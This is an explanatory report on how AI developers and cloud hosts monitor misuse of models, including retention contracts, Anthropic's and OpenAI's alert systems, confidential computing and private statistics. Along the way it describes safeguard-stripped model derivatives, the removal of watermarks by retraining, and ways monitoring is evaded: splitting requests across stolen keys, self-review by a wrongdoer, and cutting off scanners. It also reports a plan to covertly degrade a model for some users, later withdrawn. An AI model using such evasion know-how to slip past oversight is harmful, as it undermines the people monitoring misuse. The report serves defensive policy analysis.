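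A developer can also monitor public derivatives, the modified versions of its model that other people post online. It can download a version advertised as uncensored, test what it will do, and see how many times it has been downloaded. This can reveal an important step in the spread of misuse, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for thousands of people who couldn't have done it themselves. The developer may be able to get a website to remove the file, but that won't delete copies people have already downloaded. The developer also can't see versions that are kept private, and it can't tell from a download count whether a copy went to a safety researcher or a fraudster.

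Watermarks are statistical patterns in a model's output. In a common design, the software that picks each word slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, and a detector with the key counts them. If 50% of the words in ordinary text are favoured and 60% in watermarked text, a 200-word watermarked message would contain about 120 favoured words instead of 100, while chance typically moves the count by about 7. In a 20-word message, the count would be about 12 instead of 10, a difference chance could easily produce. A watermark could therefore link a batch of fake news articles to a model, though not to a person. It would miss short messages and harmful uses that produce no published text, such as getting advice on breaking into a network.

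Open weights make watermarking much harder. A host can apply a watermark with software it controls, but people who download the model choose their own software. The developer therefore has to train the watermark into the weights, and Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove it by further training or by editing the weights.

Fingerprints identify the model rather than its output. A developer might train its model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, then ask a suspicious chatbot that question. The right answer would suggest that the chatbot runs on a copy of the model. This could expose a scam service that hides which model it uses. But the developer has to know about the service and be able to query it, and further training can weaken the fingerprint.

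Of these signals, only shared warnings are likely to describe a particular attack. A host that catches an account using an open-weight model for extortion, or a victim who recovers the attacker's files, can tell the developer and other hosts what happened. But someone has to notice the attack and have evidence of it, and a host that discards every prompt can report only what it catches at the time. Hosts can act on a warning by closing accounts or installing a safer version of the model, but the developer can't do anything about copies on private machines.

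These signals would probably not reveal a group that modifies a model privately, runs it on its own servers and publishes none of the output. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying such models takes so much hardware and skill. These groups are also best able to work in private. If such a group rents servers instead, the rental company may know only that a customer is paying for a large number of chips.

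## Contract terms that give developers access

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can refuse to supply anyone who won't accept monitoring. Anthropic used this power in June 2026, when it made 30 days of data retention a condition of using its newest models, whether customers bought them directly or through a cloud company. It did not change the terms for its older models. Such a condition is easiest to introduce with a new model, because customers want the model and haven't built anything on it yet.

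### What the Covered Models policy requires

Anthropic designates a model as a Covered Model when its abilities, for example in cybersecurity or scientific reasoning, go well beyond those of earlier models and make misuse more dangerous. By November it had designated six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable, which is generally available, and the same versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic refers to "capability thresholds" in the policy but doesn't state them there, so customers can't easily predict which future models the policy will cover. Once Anthropic designates a model, the rules apply on every platform that offers it.

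Whoever stores the prompts and outputs must keep them for at least 30 days. They are then deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires longer storage. Automated systems check the stored content for signs of harm. Where Anthropic holds the content, only a small set of approved reviewers can read it. A log records each time they do, and Anthropic says the reviewers can't suppress or alter it. Eligible customers can manage the encryption keys themselves and get a log of who has had access.

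In June, Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on this data or use it "for any non-safety-related purpose". The policy provides for automatic deletion with only two exceptions. A commenter on lebovic's forum post *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* overstated the problem by objecting that 30 days is only a minimum, so Anthropic could keep the data for as long as it wanted. But Anthropic does decide what to investigate, and it can keep flagged content for up to two years.

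### How the terms changed between June and November

Anthropic kept the basic rule and added ways around it:

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the list | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both |
| Default retention | At least 30 days | At least 30 days |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Not available with any Covered Model | Temporarily available to eligible customers for Fable models |
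| Products built on Claude | No special terms | Some may offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers |
| Storage controlled by the customer | Not offered | Arriving in phases, through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| Customers with a US health data contract | Not mentioned | Directed to a list of permitted configurations |

The exemption from retention is at Anthropic's discretion. Anthropic or the cloud company contacts eligible customers, and others can apply, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy what makes a customer eligible. It also reserves the right to "modify or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse". The word "including" means Anthropic can end a customer's exemption without finding any misuse.

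Anthropic also changed its separate page on retention practices. In July, the page had two references to a technical white paper on the threats to retained data and the controls that protect it. By October, Anthropic had removed both.

### What an access agreement has to settle

Anthropic wrote the Covered Models policy for customers. A contract between a developer and a host has to settle purpose, data fields, retention, review, notice, suspension, appeal, flow-down terms, audit and cost. Anthropic and OpenAI have published short examples of terms on most of these, though their private contracts with cloud companies may go further.

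A contract's permitted purpose limits what the developer may do with the records. Without that limit, a host that also builds models would be giving a competitor free market research. Anthropic's June promise is a good short example of such a limit, but "safety" can be interpreted broadly. Anthropic treats large-scale copying of Claude's abilities as misuse, for instance, but it is also a commercial threat. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, the company had planned to secretly degrade Fable 5's performance for users who were trying to train competing models. It apologised after researchers protested, and said any such measures would be visible. Whether or not retained records played a part in that plan, it gives customers a reason to want contracts that list specific purposes, such as detecting cyberattacks and stolen accounts, and bar sales and product teams from seeing the data.

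The contract should also list the fields that the host will send. The telecoms company C Spire has agreements that stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training on its data but let both collect technical usage data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports C Spire's complaint that neither company has clearly explained what that usage data includes. A list would also help the developer. For example, if each alert includes the version of the classifier that raised it, the developer can tell whether a sudden rise in alerts came from attackers or from a software update.

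The retention period needs a minimum and a maximum. Anthropic requires "at least" 30 days for Covered Models, while AWS tells Bedrock customers that it keeps Fable content for "up to" 30 days, so only a period of exactly 30 days satisfies both.

Some customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who can see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or financial information that isn't public. Their own staff already have the training and clearance to read it, which a developer's staff lack. A contract can let the customer's or host's reviewers read the content and report their conclusion to the developer. The developer then has to trust that conclusion, which is a problem if the reviewer works for the company whose account is under suspicion.

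Contracts need a deadline for reporting incidents partly because the records expire. Suppose someone misuses a model on 1 March, the host notices on 25 March, and the contract allows seven days to report it. The developer may hear about it on 1 April, a day after the host deleted the content. The contract should require the host to preserve the relevant records as soon as it notices an incident, and to report an attack in progress within hours. Anthropic's policy covers only notice from Anthropic to a customer about a data breach, and it leaves the details to each customer's agreement.

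However, a deadline does not help with incidents that nobody has noticed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key in April. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, the key gave access to models including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Almost all the exposure came before the deadline period would begin under most contracts, so the contract also needs to require the host to look for misuse.

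When a host runs the model, the developer can't close a customer's account itself. Unless the contract lets the developer demand a suspension, it can only ask the host to act or threaten to withdraw the model, and withdrawal would also cut off every honest customer. The contract should specify how quickly the host must respond and what evidence the developer must provide.

Some suspensions will be mistakes, so customers need a way to appeal. In its August preview, OpenAI said that customers disputing a decision could choose to share relevant information. This lets an innocent customer clear its name without giving OpenAI all its content in advance. But a bank that isn't allowed to disclose the content may have little to defend itself with. Anthropic's Covered Models policy has no appeal procedure.

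### Extending the terms down the chain

A flow-down term is one that an intermediary must impose on its own customers. In the example of the claims assistant, Anthropic has a contract with AWS, AWS has one with the software firm, and the software firm has one with the insurer. If Anthropic wants an identifier for each claims handler, it has to make AWS require one from the software firm, which may need the insurer's permission to send it. If any company leaves the term out, the companies below it have no obligation to comply. Anthropic has no contract with the software firm, so it would usually have no direct claim against that firm and would have to put pressure on AWS.

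The nearest published example is the rule that lets some products pass on zero data retention (ZDR) "under terms agreed with Anthropic". Anthropic's policy doesn't set out those terms. Sensible terms would require the product's maker to identify its users, investigate complaints and report serious misuse, since it may be the only company with any records.

Flow-down terms can also conflict with promises an intermediary has already made. Customers told Anthropic that they have to notify all of their own customers and update contracts whenever they add a new company that handles data. An application builder that has promised its users zero retention can't accept a retention term from a developer without breaking or renegotiating that promise. Renegotiating takes more work when a builder has more customers, so builders may resist a term that they would accept for internal use.

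The developer also needs a right to audit the host, because a broken monitoring system can look just like an absence of misuse. Anthropic's own monitoring failed this way from May 2025 to April 2026, when traffic from vendors that supplied human feedback ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Only the vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people involved, who had about 133 million exchanges with the models. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of their alarms, so Anthropic had no record of what they would have caught.

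Monthly counts of requests screened and flagged might have revealed the fault sooner. The vendors' traffic averaged about 12 million exchanges a month, so a count of zero flags would have looked suspicious. Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had retained, which flagged 62 that weren't part of deliberate safety testing. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. A host that kept no transcripts couldn't have made that check. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither company had published an independent audit of its new monitoring design as of September.

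Finally, the contract has to specify who pays. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who store the data in their own cloud accounts pay the cloud company for storage and transfers. Payment also affects how well monitoring works. A host that pays for human reviewers has a reason to set its classifiers to raise few alerts, while a host paid per alert by the developer has a reason to send too many. A fixed fee with audits would avoid both problems.

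### How customers responded

Some customers publicly welcomed the June policy. Anthropic chose endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe for its retention page, and forum users reproduced them in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic's transparency about data handling. Stripe also endorsed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards when Anthropic announced it, because the logs would stay in Stripe's own AWS environment.

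The day after Anthropic released Fable 5, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers examined the retention requirements, because of concerns about customer data and confidential information. The Decoder adds that Microsoft's internal version of GitHub Copilot didn't list Fable 5, though it offered all the other Claude models under zero retention. At the same time, Microsoft was offering Fable 5 to its customers through Foundry and Copilot.

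The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on puzzles meant to measure reasoning, requires a zero data retention agreement from every company whose models it tests, because its results are meaningful only if developers haven't seen the private questions. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The refusal may not have lasted. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cited an ARC Prize score of around 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models, but didn't explain the terms of that test.

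In September, Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* described limits at three more companies:

- Palantir, which sells data analysis software, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its products.
- Nvidia used Anthropic's models only for less sensitive tasks and relied on its own Nemotron models for internal work.
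- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.

A large US utility cancelled a planned test of Fable because Anthropic wouldn't agree to irrevocable zero data retention, Tom's Hardware reports. The drug company Novo Nordisk kept using Claude for some tasks but banned employees from giving it proprietary data.

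These accounts all come from one report in The Information, and the companies Reuters contacted did not immediately comment. Some customers in the report also worried that developers would train on their intellectual property, and some of them distrusted OpenAI too, which hadn't introduced a retention rule like Anthropic's. So the retention rule probably explains only part of the customers' caution.

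By the time of the report, Anthropic had offered eligible customers temporary zero retention. Palantir and the utility wanted a promise that Anthropic couldn't take back. Anthropic would then have no right to start keeping records if thieves stole the utility's credentials or if the model turned out to be more dangerous than expected. A compromise would let Anthropic end the exemption only for listed reasons and only for future requests, after giving notice. Customers could then stop using the model before anyone stored their content. But notice would also warn a dishonest employee, so Anthropic might need an exception for urgent cases.

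### Bargaining when rivals don't impose the same term

In the August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic called the rule essential but wrote that customers would dislike it and that the commercial risk was real, "especially if competitors do not follow". It also gave a reason for the rule that might appeal more to customers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had caught several attacks on customers, made through their stolen accounts and keys, only by looking across many requests.

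Five days after Anthropic published the risk report, OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero retention for its most capable models and previewed its alerts-only monitoring system. It pointed out that providers of some recent models had required customers to let them keep sensitive content, which conflicted with many organisations' obligations. It also promised to announce changes early enough for customers to plan, which AWS had not done in June.

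Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was about to soften its own rule. OpenAI's offer may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had probably started work on the change earlier because customers objected to the rule. Anthropic says it developed the new system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and consulting that many would have taken more than a day.

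A developer that requires customers to accept data retention is likely to lose more of them if its rivals don't require it too. Suppose two developers sell equally good models to 1,000 businesses each, and 100 of each developer's customers object to retention. If only one developer requires it, all 100 of its objecting customers can switch to the other. If both require it, those customers must accept it or use an older or open-weight model, and each developer might lose only 20. A developer with a clearly better model can keep the requirement alone for longer, because customers who leave give up some performance. Rivals could also agree on a common rule, but competition law limits what they can agree on.

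Anthropic got much of what it wanted. Amazon and Google built retention into their services for Covered Models, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* explains that customers under the new system must still keep 30 days of content for automated checks. But Anthropic gave up holding the content of customers who choose that system, and it temporarily gave up any stored record for those with an exemption. It also told customers that it wouldn't impose a similar requirement on the latest version of Opus. Evidently, a single developer can get other companies to keep records on their servers much more easily than it can insist on reading those records.

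The concessions went mainly to large organisations, while small firms and individual subscribers still have to accept the standard rule. While the temporary exemption lasts, Anthropic may have no stored content to use in investigating a theft from some of the customers thieves would most like to target.

No public figures show how many customers refused Fable or moved to OpenAI, so we don't know how much business Anthropic lost. If Anthropic published how many customers asked for an exemption and how many left, other developers could judge whether they could accept the losses a similar rule might cause.

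### Warnings shared between companies

Companies can also warn each other about attackers without giving each other access to their usage records. In each case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Under that wording, Anthropic decides what to share and with whom.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is an obvious place to exchange such warnings because it includes the largest hosts and several of the developers whose models they sell. Observer lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the members. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told Observer that the forum's work helps companies establish criteria for judging how models perform. Setting those criteria is a different task from telling Anthropic about a suspicious account on Bedrock,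 and Amazon's membership alone doesn't show that it gives such warnings.

How a recipient can use a warning depends on what data it has stored. If Anthropic gives AWS an internet address that an attacker used, AWS can search its metadata for that address even if it has discarded every prompt. But AWS needs stored content to find earlier uses of a new trick for disguising requests.

A warning is also a poor substitute for regular access, because it covers only what the sender has noticed. To estimate how often people misuse its model, a developer would need regular figures, including the number of requests the host examined.

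A mistaken warning to other developers can do more harm than a mistaken suspension. If Anthropic wrongly suspends a security company, that company can use another developer's model while it appeals. But if Anthropic also warns five other developers and they all act on the warning, the security company may lose access to every leading model at once. A sharing agreement should therefore require the sender to state how confident it is, include some evidence and correct mistakes promptly. Each recipient should check its own records before closing an account.

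The agreement should also require the cloud platform to tell the developer what it did in response to a warning. If Anthropic warns AWS about a hacking group and AWS closes the group's Bedrock accounts without telling Anthropic, Anthropic's report on the group's campaign will leave out everyone the group attacked through Bedrock.

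## Monitoring content without handing it to the developer

Some customers won't let a developer's employees read their files but will let its software read them, provided the software reports only that something looks wrong. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both built monitoring systems based on this compromise. Both companies promise that their staff won't see the content. The systems compare many requests with one another, which the older form of zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't allow.

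These promises restrict what people can do, but they don't restrict software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software written by the developer still has to unlock and read the data, wherever the customer keeps it. A customer therefore needs to know who runs that software and what it can send out.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) to eligible customers on 23 November 2026. Suppose the software firm that built the claims assistant buys Claude Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic and sets up EFS. The firm first creates storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account and chooses the encryption keys, access rules and audit logging.

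When a claims handler asks a question, Claude answers as usual, and Anthropic's real-time safeguards still screen the request. Anthropic then sends a record of the exchange to the firm's storage and, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, promptly deletes its temporary copy. These records, which Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data", can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, and the firm's staff can't read them directly, according to *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. Sealing the records presumably stops employees from browsing them. It may also protect the model's reasoning, which a competitor could use as training data.

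Monitoring software then examines the stored records together. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software does "occasional 15-minute scans". That could mean each scan takes 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. If it covers only 15 minutes, the 30 days of records would be of little use unless the software had some other way to connect today's requests with last week's.

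If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but leaves out the prompts and responses. The security team can collect the case from the firm's storage or through an API, and feed it into the system that gathers alerts from the firm's other software. The team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Since staff can't read the sealed records, they presumably look up the transcripts in the firm's own logs or use a tool that unseals them.

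Suppose a case contains 12 transcripts from one night that were flagged as cyber misuse. If the firm finds that none of them came from its application, it can conclude that someone has stolen its key, cancel the key and tell Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't have worked this out so easily, because it would have known that the account had a cyber alert but not whether one of the firm's engineers was running an authorised security test.

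Anthropic seems to have changed, or at least expanded, its account of who gets the alert. Its September announcement said that flags go directly to the customer and didn't mention a copy for Anthropic. In November, Turow said that Anthropic gets an alert too, though it can't open the related data. Abdullahi describes what Anthropic receives as "monitoring metadata", which could be anything from a bare notification to most of the fields in the Safety Case. Under its older ZDR agreements, Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers without the content.

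EFS applies to ordinary requests through Anthropic's main interface, but not to everything a customer can do with Claude. Anthropic's batch service and its service for running agents don't work under EFS, while other features work but aren't covered. For example, if the firm lets Claude execute code on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic can keep data from that session for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features, so a programmer could move confidential claim files out of EFS by switching on a tool.

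It is also not entirely clear whether Anthropic keeps flagged content. Help Net Security reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after moving the data to the customer's storage. But Anthropic's documentation still includes a two-year retention rule for flagged content, which overrides ZDR. That rule may apply only to requests that real-time classifiers flag before the transfer. A bank that chose EFS so that Anthropic would never hold its data should get written confirmation of whether the rule applies.

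### Who runs the scanner, and what reaches Anthropic

The cloud company runs the scanner on Amazon Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud. Anthropic is the data processor for its own platform, Claude Platform on AWS and the version of Claude it manages on Google Cloud, so it appears to run the scanner on all three. Support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come.

Google already does some of this work for Anthropic. It uses its abuse monitoring to check that customers who use Claude follow Anthropic's terms, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

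All the published accounts agree that Anthropic gets no content when Amazon or Google runs the scanner, but they differ on whether it gets anything else. Turow spoke of "Anthropic software run by the cloud service" and said that Anthropic will get an alert, without making an exception for any platform. Help Net Security reports that on Bedrock and the Google-managed service "the entire data flow" stays within the cloud company's environment, which, taken literally, would include the alert.

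Most likely, "data flow" refers to the conversations, and Anthropic still receives an alert without the content. Turow was describing exactly this arrangement, and Anthropic would have little reason to supply the software and then give up its only output. But Amazon's guidance rules out sharing the content without saying who receives the scan results. Bedrock customers also contract with Amazon, so after a customer's security team reviews a case, it may report to Amazon and leave Amazon to decide whether to tell Anthropic.

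Bedrock is behind Anthropic's own platform in another respect. AWS gives zero retention to customers eligible for EFS until 31 December 2026. After that, it will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS describes storage in the customer's own account, under the customer's own keys, as something the program plans to add. By November, however, Help Net Security listed Bedrock among the platforms where EFS was available. Some of Amazon's largest Claude customers may therefore have no stored record to scan for the rest of the year.

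These customers are also exempt from the review by Amazon's staff that other Fable users on Bedrock must accept. With EFS, only people who work for the customer look at suspicious conversations.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), also uses software to look for patterns across related requests. In its August preview, OpenAI said that customers with ZDR would keep the content on infrastructure they control. It said it was also developing an option in which OpenAI would store the content, encrypted under keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

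In both cases the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A bank's security team testing the bank's own defences might trigger an alert that OpenAI sees only as "cyber, high". If OpenAI then acted against the account, the bank would have to appeal and decide how much of the test to disclose.

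The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. By late November, OpenAI listed three arrangements in its documentation, and two of them give the company more access than its August preview suggested:

| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
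| ZDR with PSP | The customer | The customer; OpenAI's automated systems |
| Private Retention with PSP, formerly "Eyes Off" | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | OpenAI's automated systems; staff only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, for content its classifiers flag | OpenAI's automated systems and staff |

OpenAI reserves the right to replace ZDR with one of the other two arrangements for particular models and customers, after giving those customers written notice. It can impose Safety Retention only if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but Private Retention has no such condition. In August it had presented PSP as the way to keep offering ZDR. Presumably that is still true for most customers, but customers can't count on keeping ZDR permanently.

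Private Retention resembles the second option from August, except that OpenAI's description of it doesn't mention keys held by the customer. It also may not produce a full record. OpenAI's rules for one of the services covered allow it to keep flagged content and "a sample of requests". If the sample were one request in ten, OpenAI would keep about four of the 40 requests in a harmful project, plus any that a classifier had flagged. A customer's own storage under ZDR with PSP could give the scanner much more content to examine.

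OpenAI promised a technical white paper on PSP for September. The paper evidently exists, because by 23 November OpenAI's documentation referred readers to its Appendix A for more about Private Retention. A separate guide covers setting up customer-controlled storage. The August preview didn't explain how the software gets to use customers' keys or how often it raises a false alarm, so those two documents are the places to look for answers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details on false positives beyond the option to appeal.

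### Private Inference and confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data in transit and in storage. A model can't work on an encrypted prompt, though, so the host has to decrypt it first, and someone who controls the server could then copy it. OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its servers process them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a closed test with a few customers on 25 November. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that OpenAI hadn't explained in detail how the service works, or said who was testing it, what it would cost or when it would launch. The service uses confidential computing, a technique Apple already uses for Siri requests it handles in the cloud.

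Confidential computing uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine that the processor isolates from everything else running there. The processor encrypts this area's memory, so even an administrator with full control of the server can copy only scrambled data. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, this protection used to be available only for ordinary processors, but Nvidia has extended it to the graphics chips that run large models.

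Isolation isn't much use if the isolated program itself saves every prompt to a disk. Customers therefore need to know which program is running, and they find out through remote attestation:

1. The hardware computes a hash of all the software in the protected area, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it.
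3. The customer's computer checks the signature, and so learns that the hash came from a real chip and not from a program pretending to be one.
4. It compares the hash with the one for software that the customer has decided to trust.
5. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can open it, and sends it.

If an engineer added a line that saved prompts, the hash would no longer match and the customer's computer would refuse to send anything. This protects customers only if someone has examined the trusted version and everyone gets the same list of trusted versions. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that records its software in a log that nobody can secretly edit, so a host can't quietly show one customer a different version.

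The researchers also measured how much these checks slow a model down, running Meta's Llama 3 8B on Intel processors and an Nvidia H100. Their system increased the chip's computing time by a single-digit percentage. That figure excludes any slowdown from the protected hardware itself, which they measured separately, and Llama 3 8B is far smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra. For now, OpenAI seems to be limited mainly by the supply of confidential computing capacity. The project's leader said the company was acquiring more in order to expand.

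A host could use the same hardware to protect the model as well as the customer. *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and the research company Pattern Labs, describes a single system that must hide both the prompts and the model's weights from the company that runs the servers. Hiding the weights is attractive to a developer that rents out its model through a cloud. But a cloud company that adopted both protections could no longer see the content, and at present the cloud is often the only company in a position to monitor that content.

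Private inference alone would make monitoring harder, because someone could plan an attack with a model and neither the host nor the developer could see it. The remedy is to put the safety software inside the protected area, where it can read the prompts, refuse some of them and send out a short signal. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk abstract by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues for this approach on the grounds that confidential computing and attestation can strengthen both safety measures and privacy. To find patterns over several weeks, the software would also have to save encrypted records that only an approved version of itself could open later.

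According to the LessWrong essay, customers would still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring systems themselves. The monitoring systems matter most here, because a monitor inside the protected area reads everything and is designed to send information out of it.

### Statistics without conversations

A developer that wants to know whether people have begun using its model for a new kind of fraud needs totals, and may not need to identify anyone. Anthropic built Clio for questions like this, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A model notes the topic of each conversation, then software groups conversations with similar topics. The model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details, and the tool discards any group with too few people or conversations. An analyst sees only the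 groups' titles, summaries and sizes.

The researchers tested Clio on a large set of invented conversations whose topics they knew in advance. It recovered the right mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also ran it on a million real conversations from Anthropic's own app. Clio can be useful for safety. For example, it once exposed a network of accounts that was producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. But to act on that, Anthropic had to trace the group back to individual accounts, which a developer couldn't do with a version of Clio that provided only statistics.

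Clio's privacy also depends on a model remembering to leave things out. Differential privacy replaces this with a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise to the results. If $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of conversations that differ only in one person's data, a program $M$ is differentially private when, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

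The smaller the number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the less anyone can learn about whether a particular person was in the data. If each person can add at most 1 to a count and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the standard method adds noise that typically moves the count by about 1.4. A published total of 40,000 people asking for help with spreadsheets would hardly change, while a total of 3 people asking about nerve agents might come out as 1 or 5.

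Protecting business customers requires much more noise. To protect a whole company that can contribute up to 1,000 conversations, the noise has to be 1,000 times as large, or about 1,400. The total of 40,000 would still be accurate to within a few per cent, but the noise would hide a new type of fraud that appeared in 500 conversations.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private system similar to Clio. The system adds noise when it groups conversations, and builds each summary from keywords that many users share instead of having a model summarise the conversations directly. Compared with a Clio-like system without differential privacy, it still produced meaningful summaries and was more resistant to a test for whether a given conversation was in the data.

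Differential privacy hides what any one participant does, including an attacker, which limits its use for monitoring. Differentially private statistics can show that romance scams doubled in October. They can also show that hundreds of accounts are sending variations of one prompt, if the system treats each account as a separate person. But they can't identify a single account that is breaking into a hospital's network, so the developer will still need alerts for that.

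### What the customer, host and developer each see

The table assumes that each design works as its makers describe. When the developer is also the host, the third column covers the developer's software and the fourth covers its staff.

| Design | Customer | Host | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFS run by Anthropic | Safety Cases and its own logs | Software reads the content | An alert without content, and the customer's report |
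| EFS run by Amazon or Google | Safety Cases and its own logs | Software reads the content; staff don't | No content; an alert, according to Anthropic |
| ZDR with PSP | Full alerts and its own content | Software reads the content | Category and severity, and anything the customer shares |
| Private Retention with PSP | Its own logs, and probably full alerts | Software reads flagged content and a sample | Probably category and severity |
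| Private Inference without a monitor | Its own prompts and answers | Nothing readable | Nothing readable |
| Clio or a private successor | Nothing, unless the host publishes results | Software reads the content | Topics and approximate totals |

### If the reviewer is the wrongdoer

EFS relies on customers to investigate themselves. This works well for stolen keys, because the firm is the victim and wants the thief out. It also works when one employee of a large bank misuses Claude, since the bank has a security department that doesn't report to that employee. It fails if the company itself is behind the misuse, or if the person reviewing a case also caused it. The reviewer can then close the case as a false alarm, and Anthropic has no transcript to check.

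Anthropic's main protection is that it receives the alerts itself. If an account produces six serious alerts in a month and its owner calls all six mistakes, Anthropic can ask questions or stop serving the account. It also limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should exclude a criminal group with only a new company name and a credit card. Neither measure would stop an established company from lying about a single incident. A company could also cut off the scanner by changing its keys or deleting records, so a missing scan should count as an alert.

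OpenAI's design depends less on the customer's honesty, because OpenAI decides how to respond to the signal and doesn't have to wait for a report. A customer that is misusing the model can refuse to share its content, but it can't end OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI can also use Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged content from a customer it considers a severe risk.

But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing before using Safety Retention, and can review only what the customer does afterwards. A careful wrongdoer would move to another developer after receiving the notice. The measure is more useful against a company with a persistent problem it can't control, such as an application builder whose users keep creating new accounts.

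With Private Inference, any enforcement has to happen inside the protected area. The safety software could refuse a request immediately, without anyone's cooperation. The customer can't overrule the refusal and has nobody to appeal to unless the software reports it.

### Patterns across customers

Customer-held storage keeps each customer's evidence separate, under its own keys. The scanner can compare sessions and accounts within one bank, but comparing them across banks would require pooling the banks' data, which they chose this system to avoid.

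Suppose an attacker has stolen keys from four companies and splits a 40-request project equally among them. Each company's scanner checks ten requests. If ten aren't enough to look suspicious, none of the scanners raises an alert and Anthropic has nothing to combine. If all four raise one, Anthropic learns that four unrelated companies had a cyber alert in the same week, which might happen in any week without a shared attacker.

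Anthropic can make up for some of this with metadata. On its own platform, it can check whether the thief used the four keys from the same internet addresses. It can't do this on Bedrock, where Amazon can make the check, but only among its own customers. Anthropic can also study attacks on customers under standard retention and update the scanner to look for the same methods everywhere. This helps against attackers who reuse known techniques, but a new technique that appears only among EFS customers would take longer to find.

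OpenAI names coordination between accounts as one of the risks that PSP should detect. With customer-controlled storage, OpenAI has the same difficulty as Anthropic in detecting coordination between accounts that belong to different customers. Private Retention is better suited to this, because OpenAI holds the logs in its own infrastructure and its software could in principle search them together, though it would be searching a sample.

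A scanner could also add a fingerprint of the flagged prompt to each alert, using a method that gives similar prompts similar fingerprints. The developer could then see, without reading any prompts, that four customers had received variations of the same request. Or several customers could release their keys to one scanner inside a protected area, and the scanner would compare their records and report only the matches. Both methods would reveal a little more than a category and a severity, but a bank might accept that to learn that the same thief had attacked three of its competitors.

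Clio-style analysis handles these patterns best, as the spam network showed, but it has to read everyone's content in one place before discarding the details.

### Judging an alarm without the content

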